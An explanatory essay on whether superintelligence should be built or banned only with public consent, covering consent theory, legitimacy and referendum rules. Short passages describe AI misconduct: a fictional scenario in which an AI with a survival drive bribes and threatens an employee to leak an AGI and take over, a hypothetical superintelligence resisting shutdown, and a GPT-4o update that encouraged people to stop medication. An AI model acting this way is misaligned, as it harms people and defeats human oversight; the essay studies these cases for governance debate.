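# Governing Superintelligence by Consent, and Public Suspicion of Imposed Restrictions

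## What does it mean to govern superintelligence by consent?

Governing superintelligence by consent means that nobody may build, deploy or restrict AI far more capable than humans until the people it would affect have agreed through a stated procedure. That procedure might be a referendum, a parliamentary vote on the specific question, or a process that relies on a citizens' assembly, where ordinary people chosen by lottery hear evidence and make recommendations. Supporters apply an old principle of democratic theory, that people are entitled to a say in the decisions that bind them, to a technology that a few companies are building and that could change life for everyone. Critics reply that most people know too little about AI to judge, that agreement on this scale takes too long, and that a country that waits for it may lose out to one that does not.

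### Superintelligence and frontier AI

Superintelligence is AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every cognitive task, though definitions vary. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by company founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta uses a stricter definition, AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", so a system would not qualify if humans were still better at even one skill. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that there is no generally agreed technical threshold. This is a problem for anyone who wants public consent before superintelligence exists, because someone has to decide when a project counts as a superintelligence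 project, and whoever decides will have a good deal of power.

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, whether or not they are superintelligent. For example, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January. Most practical proposals apply to frontier models, because a superintelligence would presumably start out as one.

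By autumn 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies were talking as if superintelligence were close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that another year or two of the existing trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that superintelligence "is arriving" and that models now lacked only specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Elon Musk said the same day that it had arrived, as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, a claim that Common Dreams, a progressive news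 site, described as unverified. The Common Dreams article also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence at all and worries instead about the people who control the software. The executives have a product to sell, though Amodei and Wang also warned against building superintelligence carelessly.

### Consent and top-down restriction

A top-down restriction is a limit that a government, an international body or a company sets without a procedure that includes those bound by it. For example, OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 an international authority, modeled on the nuclear inspectorate IAEA, that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Amodei (2026) also outlined restrictions, through national legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,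 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his proposal includes risk assessments before training, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Consent concerns how people reach a decision, not how restrictive it is, so a government can adopt either a ban or permissive rules with or without consent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist. A legislature could pass that text without the public's consent. A country that holds national referendums could instead put the same text to its voters, and if they approved it, the ban would have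 their consent.

Permission to build superintelligence can also be imposed on the public. A government might license a project that most of its citizens oppose, and where no rule exists, companies go ahead on their own authority. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes the present arrangement as a handful of frontier companies and a couple of governments deciding for everyone else. On her description, the status quo is already imposed, and a restriction would only replace one imposed choice with another.

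Some people want a halt imposed from above, followed by a public decision about what comes next. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, responded to Wang by calling for an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China, so that society could then "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". People have agreed to almost nothing so far, and whether such a halt respects their consent or pre-empts it depends on how one views what they have already agreed to.

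Ordinary statutes and agreements among AI companies don't fit well in either category. Voters choose the legislators who pass a statute, but usually nobody asks them about AI in particular, and people in other countries get no vote. As for company agreements, in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Every company bound by such limits would have consented to them, but almost nobody else affected would have.

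### Five degrees of involvement

Consent is the demanding end of a range. What changes along the range is how much the public's answer binds the people who asked.

1. Informing. The public learns what is going on and gets no channel for a reply. In November 2026 OpenAI decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), despite the commercial sensitivity of the figures, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.
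2. Consulting. The decision-maker asks for views and stays free to ignore them. A Brazilian commission set up in March 2022 to draft a single AI law worked for more than 240 days through meetings, seminars and public hearings. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, credits the openness of the process but finds it unclear whether anything the public contributed changed the bill.
3. Deliberating. Participants learn about the issue and argue it out with each other before giving an opinion. Meta held online Community Forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, on matters such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Meta still made the decisions.
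4. Co-deciding. The public's answer becomes part of the decision. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. This is a partial case at best, since Anthropic remained free to stop: a small internal team, with some outside experts and input from the model, wrote the document of principles that it published for Claude in January 2026.
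5. Holding a veto. The project cannot start, or the ban cannot end, until the public agrees. Here the AI examples are proposals, chiefly the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a prohibition to stand until, among other conditions, it has strong public buy-in.

The public consents in the full sense only if it has a veto. Companies and governments that advertise "public input" mostly offer consultation or deliberation, which may be worth having but still leave those companies and governments with the power to decide.

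The degrees also don't measure how many people take part or how hard they think. Ter-Minassian distinguishes participatory democracy, which aims at breadth through votes, surveys and public comments, from deliberative democracy, which aims at depth and usually works in small groups with trained moderators. A referendum can give a veto to millions of people who have spent ten minutes on the question, while an assembly can give about a hundred people months of study but no power to bind anyone. Proposals for AI that combine the two approaches, including Landemore's, are meant to provide both breadth and depth.

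### Three kinds of legitimacy

Writers on AI often conflate two senses of legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. Fritz Scharpf and later Vivien Schmidt, political scientists who study the European Union, also divide legitimacy by its source: who takes part (input), how the process runs (throughput) and how good the results are (output).

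An example shows how these can differ. Suppose a country requires a licence for training any model above a certain capability level. An agency tests the model and may refuse the licence. After each approval, the company must wait 90 days before using the new model to build the next one.

Input legitimacy depends on who helped make that rule. The rule has a fair amount if an elected parliament set the capability level after a public vote, but little if five companies supplied the number and a minister signed it. Even the elected parliament represents only its own country, while a failure of the licensed model could hurt people anywhere.

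Throughput legitimacy depends on what happens between the making of a rule and its effects. Relevant questions include whether the agency publishes its reasons, whether a company can appeal a refusal and a citizen can challenge an approval, and whether officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists. If two agencies enforced the same rule, one openly and the other in secret, only the open one would deserve much confidence.

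Output legitimacy depends on results. The rule does well if it stops dangerous systems and lets useful ones through. It does badly if companies learn to train just under the threshold, or if the 90-day wait delays medical research without making anyone safer. A rule's output legitimacy doesn't depend on whether it was made democratically or written by three experts over a weekend.

Ter-Minassian sets out the argument for putting results first and leaving decisions to experts. Drawing on Étienne Klein's *Le goût du vrai*, she notes that science settles claims by evidence and not by majority, and she cites the Covid-19 lockdowns as a case where epidemiological expertise rightly overrode public opinion. She adds that AI develops faster than democracies can deliberate. The lockdowns give her argument only limited support, though, because epidemiologists advised and governments decided. The capability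 level in the licensing rule depends partly on whether a model can evade its monitors, a factual question that a vote cannot answer. It also depends on how much danger a country should accept in exchange for faster medical research, which is a value judgment that knowing how neural networks work gives nobody a special right to make.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better is entitled to rule. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) uses it to argue against giving a superintelligent system authority over people. Rost also argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost is writing about government by AI, but part of the worry also applies to people governing AI. An agency that tests a model much cleverer than its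 own staff may not be able to tell whether the rule is working. Output legitimacy then depends on trust in the agency, which the other two kinds of legitimacy were supposed to support.

### From 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's founders described a version of this idea in a company document on 22 May 2023. They wrote that the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight", and that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". They admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Brockman said at about the same time that the company was looking at Wikipedia for inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

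The offer covered only bounds and defaults, which govern how a system behaves once it exists. The founders decided for themselves that superintelligence should be built, arguing that the benefits would be enormous and that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. They also wanted developers to be exempt from licences and audits below a high capability threshold.

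A month later, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for selecting citizens by lottery. In 2025 the demand for consent extended to whether superintelligence should be built at all. Rost reports that the Statement on Superintelligence has more than 133,000 signatures and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Rost also cites researchers who consider building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent an impermissible imposition.

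In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement addressed to economists, policymakers and technology leaders. Landemore objected that the statement mentioned society only once, as a beneficiary. She proposed consulting people worldwide through the AI companies' own chatbots to produce a first draft of common principles within months, then correcting it through slower human deliberation. She conceded that this first draft would have limited legitimacy.

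By the end of November OpenAI had moved some distance from its 2023 position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote alongside it that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, which is a far larger question than bounds and defaults. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and the two principles NDTV Profit reports from the company's post are standards for developers to share. How society would decide remains about as open as it was in 2023.

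All these proposals raise two questions that people tend to answer together. The first is the moral question of whether those who build or restrict superintelligence have a duty to give everyone else a say. If they do, that duty holds even where asking is slow and the answer is unwelcome, and no survey finding could remove it. The second is the factual question of whether seeking people's agreement makes them more willing to accept the resulting rules, including rules they dislike. The answer to either question could be yes even if the answer to the other is no.

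## Whose agreement would count, and what would count as giving it?

If the builders of superintelligence owe other people a say, somebody has to work out which people, and what would count as their consent. Philosophers have argued over both questions for more than three centuries, mostly while trying to explain why anyone should obey a government. Their answers only partly carry over to AI. People can leave a country, though often with great difficulty, but they could not count on being able to move out of a superintelligence's reach.

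The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. Consent in this sense is more than approval, since a patient who consents to surgery permits the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. Simmons adds that people must consent knowingly and voluntarily, so a yes under threat of violence doesn't count. The patient can authorise surgery only on herself, and by the same logic, someone who wants superintelligence badly enough to risk her life for it can accept that risk for herself but not for her neighbours.

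### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Express consent is the simple case, in which a person says yes, signs or votes in favour. John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), thought nobody could doubt that it binds. But hardly anybody gives it. Simmons points out that most people are never in a situation where it would even be appropriate to expressly consent to their government. The same is true of superintelligence, since no government has put the question to its voters. Engineers and investors who join AI companies have arguably said yes, but only on their own behalf. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence have expressly said no, at least for now.

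The public's consent to a company's plans could be valid even if the company has a bad character. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that consent to clearly unjust institutions doesn't bind, because such institutions resemble extortion. But Simmons argues that a promise to a villain is still binding unless it is a promise to help with the villainy. If he is right, people who distrust AI companies have to object to what the companies propose to do, not just to their character.

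Because express consent is so rare, Locke relied on tacit consent. He argued that anyone who owns land under a government, rents a room there for a week or merely travels its roads has agreed to obey its laws while doing so. David Hume thought this absurd. In *Of the Original Contract*, he argued that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who is carried aboard a ship asleep and must either accept the captain's rule or jump into the sea and drown. The comparison fits superintelligence even better than government, because some artisans did emigrate, while people may have no way to leave a superintelligence's reach.

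Tacit consent does occur in everyday settings. In Simmons's example, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that attendance at the next one will be compulsory, and members who raise no objection have agreed. Silence counts as agreement there only under certain conditions. T. R. Edward, who discusses the same example, lists two of them: people must have a reasonable period in which to object, and objecting must be reasonably easy. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* also requires a clear choice free of coercion. To obtain tacit consent in the same way, an AI company would have to announce its plan to everyone, wait for objections and be ready to drop the plan, and none has done so for superintelligence.

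Matej Cíbik's *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (2022) tries to defend tacit consent by treating it as the absence of active dissent, regardless of where a person lives. That may help a government whose citizens can protest freely and mostly don't, but it is less useful to the builders of superintelligence because many people actively dissent from what they are doing.

Other theorists ask what people would agree to, whether or not they have. In Rawls's version, people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. This method doesn't settle whether they would accept the risks of superintelligence. Someone could argue that a person who might turn out to be either a healthy programmer or a dying patient would accept some risk for the chance of a cure, or that she would refuse any serious chance of extinction because it would leave her no place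 in society at all.

The Routledge entry separates three meanings of "hypothetical consent": what fully rational people would accept, what real people would have accepted if pressed, and what real people would have accepted had they been able to answer. It counts only the last as a genuine justification by consent, the kind a doctor has for treating an unconscious accident victim. Most of the public can answer, so a company that relies on what people would say, without asking them, does not have their consent. Jean Hampton objected that hypothetical consent implies a Platonic view of authority, like rule by philosopher-kings, in which whoever is wise enough to know what everyone would agree to ends up deciding for them.

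### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

Using a chatbot is not valid consent to superintelligence, although some defenders of the AI companies argue that the public has already agreed by using the products. Valid consent requires information, the freedom to refuse and the power to withdraw, and users lack all three. The defenders' argument is still stronger than Locke's claim that a traveller on the highway tacitly consents to government, because millions of people deliberately open a chatbot every day and nobody forces them to. Their use is good evidence that they find chatbots helpful.

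Anil Dash (2025) writes in *The Internet of Consent* that consent doesn't exist on the modern internet: people don't read the terms of service, and companies train AI on websites without asking the people who made them. Even a user who read every clause would learn what the company may do with her conversations but nothing about what its models will be capable of in three years, which the company doesn't know either. Her agreement at most authorises the company to run the chatbot she is using.

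A person's freedom to refuse depends on what she is refusing. *Political Obligation*, in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, draws on Simmons to distinguish accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. A villager who won't help with a public well, but goes out of his way to draw water from it, has accepted the benefit and may owe his share of the work. Nobody accepts national defence this way, because nobody inside the country can avoid it. A chatbot user chooses the benefit, as the villager does, and so may fairly owe the company its fee. Superintelligence would be like national defence, because it would affect even people who had never touched a computer.

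Even refusing to use a chatbot can get an employee in trouble if her boss expects her to use one. A business that reads the contract and compares suppliers before it signs comes closer to real consent. Its position is like that of a foreigner who knows a country's laws before he settles there, which Hume allowed was the truest case of tacit consent. But the business, too, has agreed only to the service in the contract.

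Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they want AI chatbots. Anthropic did gather principles from the public in 2023, but they concerned how a model should behave, not whether the company should build one.

Locke held that an obligation based on tacit consent ends when a person gives up whatever she was enjoying. A chatbot user can close her account, but the company has already spent her subscription fees, and its next model endangers her as much as it did before. Users do have some influence after a release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication,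 and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. But OpenAI could have ignored them, and it could reverse the update only because the old version still worked. If a superintelligence resisted being switched off, it might be impossible to return to an earlier state.

People can validly consent to things they can't undo, such as an amputation, but a surgeon who proposes one has to explain it with particular care. Some theorists base a government's authority on a trustee's duty to act in the people's interest, rather than on consent. Rost notes that even these theorists require that people be able to revoke the arrangement.

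### Individuals, national majorities and humanity

If consent is personal, the natural unit is the individual, and everyone has to agree, which gives each person a veto. Suppose ten villagers may build a dam only if all ten sign. The dam would be worth $1,000 to each of nine villagers, but it would flood the tenth villager's garden and lose her $500, so the village as a whole would gain $8,500. The nine must pay the gardener at least $500 for her signature, and she can hold out for far more because they have $9,000 at stake. If the nine also hold out, each insisting on keeping the full $1,000, there is no money to compensate her and the dam fails, even though a deal could have left all ten better off.

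Unanimity becomes less likely as a group grows. If each person independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, ten people will all agree about 90% of the time, a hundred people about 37% of the time, and a thousand people almost never. With eight billion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of refusal per person leaves only about a one in 3,000 chance that everyone agrees. These figures are only illustrative, since real people influence one another, but a single crank or blackmailer is enough to prevent unanimity. Locke called unanimous consent "next to impossible ever to be had". Simmons points out that if legitimacy requires unanimity, one refusal makes the government illegitimate, and on the classic theory even the citizens who consented then have no obligations to it.

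A less drastic rule would let the project proceed among willing people and require consent only for its effects on each person. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine something like this in one of several fictional scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans. A powerful taboo forbids autonomous AGI from affecting people in ways they haven't agreed to in advance. Narrow AI, built for tasks such as driving or choosing what appears on social media, is exempt. Companies therefore house AGI in closed facilities that only consenting people may enter or contact. From inside, the AGI systems run businesses by instructing human employees, and these businesses outperform those led by humans. Then an exempt social media system, which has acquired a survival drive from imitating people, bribes and frightens an employee into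 handing over a copy of an AGI. The two systems take over the internet, and a war follows.

The authors wrote the story to end in disaster, so it is not evidence that such a rule would fail. But the rule has a weakness that doesn't depend on the plot, because it covers direct contact and misses most indirect consequences. If a firm run by an AGI drives a rival out of business, the rival's workers lose their jobs without ever having agreed to it. Deciding which systems the rule covers is a problem here too, since it may leave out the dangerous one.

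Locke's solution was to require unanimity only once. People who form a political community all agree to join, and by joining they agree to accept the majority's later decisions, because otherwise the community couldn't act. They don't need anyone else's permission to form it, since it "injures not the freedom of the rest". Simmons objects that this lets a majority bind people who never consented to the particular government it chose, which consent theory was supposed to rule out. On his reading, majority consent was also meant to apply only to the founders, not to people born later.

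National majorities have a great practical advantage because parliaments and electoral rolls already exist. But a national vote on superintelligence would badly fail Locke's condition that outsiders be left as they were. If most Americans voted to build one, Kenyans' lives would change too, and a vote for a ban might deny Kenyans medicines they had no chance to vote for.

Superintelligence would affect everyone, and some researchers demand humanity's explicit consent. Locke's theory cannot justify letting a world majority overrule the minority, because it bases majority rule on a prior agreement to form one political community, and humanity has never made such an agreement. Somebody would also have to decide whether to count people or states. Many people live under governments that punish dissent, and it is hard to see how their answers could be voluntary.

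### Everyone the decision affects

The usual argument for a worldwide say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. The idea goes back to a Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. The principle would give only a few people a say over the village dam, but many a say over a chatbot, since Dai and colleagues suggest that the affected population could include users' loved ones as well as the users. It would give everyone a say over superintelligence.

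The principle is harder to apply than it sounds because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide and how it turns out. A superintelligence project that fails may hurt only its investors, while one that succeeds changes everyone's life, and people have to vote before they know which will happen. The sensible reading therefore includes everyone the project might affect. It doesn't settle how much of a say each person gets, and a say can be much weaker than a veto. The principle also applies to bans, so patients who hope for a cure count too, along with people who fear extinction.

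Most of the people a superintelligence could affect may not have been born yet. Locke insisted that a father's agreement cannot bind his son. Hume replied that each generation could choose its own government if people arrived and departed all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, but because generations overlap, the young must mostly fit in with the institutions they find. They can at least amend a constitution later, but no later generation could undo an extinction, or perhaps stop a superintelligence from keeping its makers in power forever.

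Future people can't give express or tacit consent, so they are the closest match to the unconscious patient. The doctor has a fair idea what her patient would want, though, whereas what future people want, and even which people exist, may depend on the choice. The safest guess seems to be that they would want their options kept open, which favours delay. But delay could permanently close options for people alive now, since some might die of diseases that an earlier superintelligence would have cured.

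### Why neither default has everyone's consent

Suppose the ten villagers are arguing about a dangerous machine instead of a dam, and seven want to build it while three object. The machine won't be built if building requires all ten to agree, but it will be if anyone may build until all ten agree to forbid it. Both rules require unanimity and the villagers' opinions are the same, but the side that prefers the default gets its way without needing anyone's agreement.

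Building superintelligence imposes a risk on people who object to it. Forbidding it denies possible benefits to people who want them and forces would-be builders to stop. Neither choice has everyone's consent, and majority voting only decides who has to accept a result they oppose.

People who object to building superintelligence reply that these impositions are not equal. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* notes that leading figures at the AI companies have said publicly that everyone on Earth might die. In ordinary morality, endangering a stranger's life requires a far better excuse than failing to do the stranger a favour. Going without an AI-designed drug leaves a patient no worse off than before, whereas superintelligence could kill people. Governments can also lift a ban if it proves to be a mistake.

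Those who want to build can answer that a ban goes beyond refusing favours, because it uses force to stop willing researchers, investors and patients from cooperating with each other. Enforcing it might also require the global surveillance regime that OpenAI's founders predicted. Critch and Tsimerman, who want to prevent extinction, accept that somebody has to hold the power to prevent it. People also impose risks on strangers all the time, by driving past them or flying over their houses, and ordinary life would stop if each stranger had to agree first. Locke made a similar point in *The Second Treatise of Government* about a man gathering acorns from common land, writing that "man had starved" if this had required the consent of all mankind.

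Locke's acorn example helps the builders less than they might hope, because he allowed people to take from the commons only where they left enough for others. The comparison with driving depends on the size of the risk. Societies accept traffic because the danger to any one bystander is small and drivers must carry licences and insurance. The builders would have the better argument if the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone were one in a billion, but not if it were one in twenty, and insurance could not compensate anyone if everyone died. Consent theory can't be used to estimate that chance, but it does suggest that people should have to justify running a large and irreversible risk before they take it, and should also have to justify forbidding a system that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

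### Social license and public justification

Since consent from everyone is out of reach, many writers settle for less. One lesser standard is a social license, which a company has when the public accepts its work widely enough for it to carry on without serious opposition. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, thinks the frontier companies' license is already under strain, citing opposition to data centres and doubts about whether most people will gain from AI. He proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens to select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of the three. The council would have no vote, however, on whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

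Under social license, individuals have no right to refuse, and nobody has to knowingly authorise anything. People who don't protest may be content, but they may also be uninformed or resigned. Even willing acceptance of a decision is different from making it, as Hume saw in England's revolution of 1688. A majority of some seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million, and he didn't doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly.

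Simmons raises a sharper objection in *Political Obligation and Authority*. If legitimacy rests on people's attitudes, a state could make itself more legitimate by misleading its subjects. An AI company whose chatbots talk to much of the public every day would be unusually well placed to try this. The objection applies equally to "public buy-in" if opinion polls are the only test of it. Still, the public can withdraw a social license at any time, which is one advantage it has over a single vote.

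Public justification requires those in power to give reasons for their decisions, rather than to obtain the public's actual agreement. Rost summarises Rawls's principle as holding that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who hold power must justify it in terms that citizens can follow. A government that licensed superintelligence because the project would enrich its backers would fail this test, since it could not justify the decision to everyone else who bore the risk. It might pass if it had good evidence that the project would save many lives with very little danger. A ban on the ground that God forbids thinking machines would also fail, because it could not be justified to unbelievers.

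This standard protects minorities better than social license does, because a popular policy still fails if the reasons behind it are bad. But officials could formally meet it without consulting any citizens, and someone has to decide whose objections are reasonable, which brings back Hampton's worry about philosopher-kings. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would accept a law as legitimate only if it came out of real discussion among free and equal citizens. That gives citizens a say, but someone who has joined every discussion and still thinks the project will kill her can be outvoted.

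## What would a ban that only public agreement can lift require?

A ban that lasts until the public agrees to end it needs a rule for telling when the public has agreed. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, has no such rule. The statement is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do the work safely and keep control of the result, and there is "strong public buy-in".

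Because both conditions have to hold, the public could veto building superintelligence but couldn't end the ban alone. The ban would stand if 90% of people wanted superintelligence but most scientists still thought it unsafe, or if the scientists were satisfied but the public wasn't.

### Who signed the statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 prominent signatories, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who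 was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The current number of signatures is unclear. The statement's own page gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō, but the Future of Life Institute's online list of open letters gives 134,015. The higher figure is more likely to be current, since a member of the House of Lords had already cited more than 100,000 in January 2026. Even that is only about one person in 60,000 worldwide, and signatories are self-selected, so neither number shows that the public wants a ban.

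Nobody involved claims that the statement is a finished policy. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, sees its purpose as making it widely known that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. His post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, complained that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but legislators who banned child labour eventually had to specify an age, and a ban on superintelligence would also need defined terms.

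"Buy-in" is especially hard to define in law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let the company build it. If support won through advertising counts as buy-in, the condition protects people much less than it appears to.

### Four ways to define public buy-in

The simplest definition is a poll threshold, where the ban ends when, say, 60% of adults tell pollsters it should. Whoever commissions the poll frames the question, and the framing can greatly affect the answers. For example, Tegmark cited a finding that 5% of Americans supported unregulated development as showing that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", which is a different question. Pollsters survey a sample of adults, usually in one country, and the people writing the rule must decide how to treat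 those who have no opinion. If 55% want to lift the ban, 25% want to keep it and 20% are unsure, the ban stays even though supporters of lifting it outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

People can withdraw their agreement in the next poll, perhaps too easily. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so if true support stayed exactly at a 60% threshold, the published figure would move above and below it by chance. A company can't start and stop a months-long training run each time the figure crosses the threshold. Requiring three successive polls with fixed wording would help, but respondents would still be giving an opinion to a stranger on the phone, which is weak authorisation for something irreversible.

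A legislative vote is more deliberate, but party leaders and committee chairs decide which text reaches the floor, and only legislators vote. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation to safeguard the public from AI. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, that legislation would have to require community approval, among other things. A later legislature can withdraw its agreement by passing the ban again.

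Even when a legislature is small, it can be unclear whose agreement counts. In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence, but the mayor, Kerry Thomson, who also represents the city, announced that she would veto the ban. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports her objection that the city might have to monitor private digital activity to enforce it.

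In a referendum, citizens answer the question themselves. A government or a group of petitioners usually writes it. Ideally, an independent commission checks the wording, because the same voters could give different answers to "Should the ban on superintelligence end?" and "Should companies be free to build superintelligence?" The count normally includes only people who vote and leaves out people in other countries. Voters can reverse the result only if someone calls a second referendum, so the law would need to say who can call one and how soon.

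A referendum result also shows what voters think only about the question on the ballot. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes reports that communities voted on roughly 45 measures concerning data centres in the American elections of 3 November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes warns against reading these results as votes on superintelligence, since the voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise.

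The last option is a citizens' assembly with a mandate, where the legislature promises beforehand to do what the assembly decides. The organisers frame the question and choose the experts who give evidence. Everyone has a chance of being drawn, but only the members, typically around a hundred, are counted. A panel that small can misrepresent the public by chance. If 55% of the population wants to lift the ban, about 18% of randomly drawn 100-person panels would start without a majority for lifting it. Balancing a panel by age and region reduces this problem only as far as those traits predict opinions about AI. Withdrawing agreement would require a new assembly, whose members might decide differently even if public opinion hadn't changed.

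A law could combine these methods, for example by having an assembly write the question for a referendum. Of the four methods, used singly, a referendum comes closest to the express consent Locke had in mind, because each voter answers the actual question knowing the vote is binding. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large the majority must be.

### One vote under three rules

Suppose a country has banned superintelligence and holds a referendum on lifting the ban. It has five regions, and ten million people vote.

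| Region | Votes cast | Lift the ban | Keep the ban | Share for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4,000,000 | 2,880,000 | 1,120,000 | 72% |
| Coast | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 60% |
| North | 1,500,000 | 690,000 | 810,000 | 46% |
| Hills | 1,500,000 | 660,000 | 840,000 | 44% |
| Islands | 1,000,000 | 370,000 | 630,000 | 37% |
| Whole country | 10,000,000 | 5,800,000 | 4,200,000 | 58% |

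Under a simple majority rule, the ban ends with 1.6 million votes to spare. Under a 60% rule, it stays because supporters of lifting it are 200,000 votes short. A double majority requires more than half of all votes and a majority in more than half of the regions. The ban stays under that rule too, because only the Capital and the Coast voted to lift it.

The rules also require different campaigns. Under the 60% rule, the losing side needs to convert 200,000 voters anywhere. Under the double majority, it could win by converting just over 60,000 people in the North, so both sides would spend their money there and largely ignore the Capital. Federations often like double majorities because they stop one big region from deciding for the rest. But they also make a voter in the North matter far more than a voter in the Capital, even though a superintelligence would endanger them equally.

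Turnout could change the result again. If 16 million people were eligible to vote, the 5.8 million who voted to lift the ban were only 36% of them, so a rule requiring approval from half of all eligible voters would keep the ban.

### Why the default matters

Now suppose the same people hold the same opinions, but the country has no ban and the referendum is on whether to introduce one. Only 42% vote for it, so the ban fails under the simple majority and the 60% rule. It also fails under the double majority, because it wins three regions but not the national vote.

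Under a simple majority rule, companies may therefore build in both cases. Under the other two rules, the country keeps its ban if it already has one and stays without a ban if it doesn't, even though the voters' opinions are identical in both cases.

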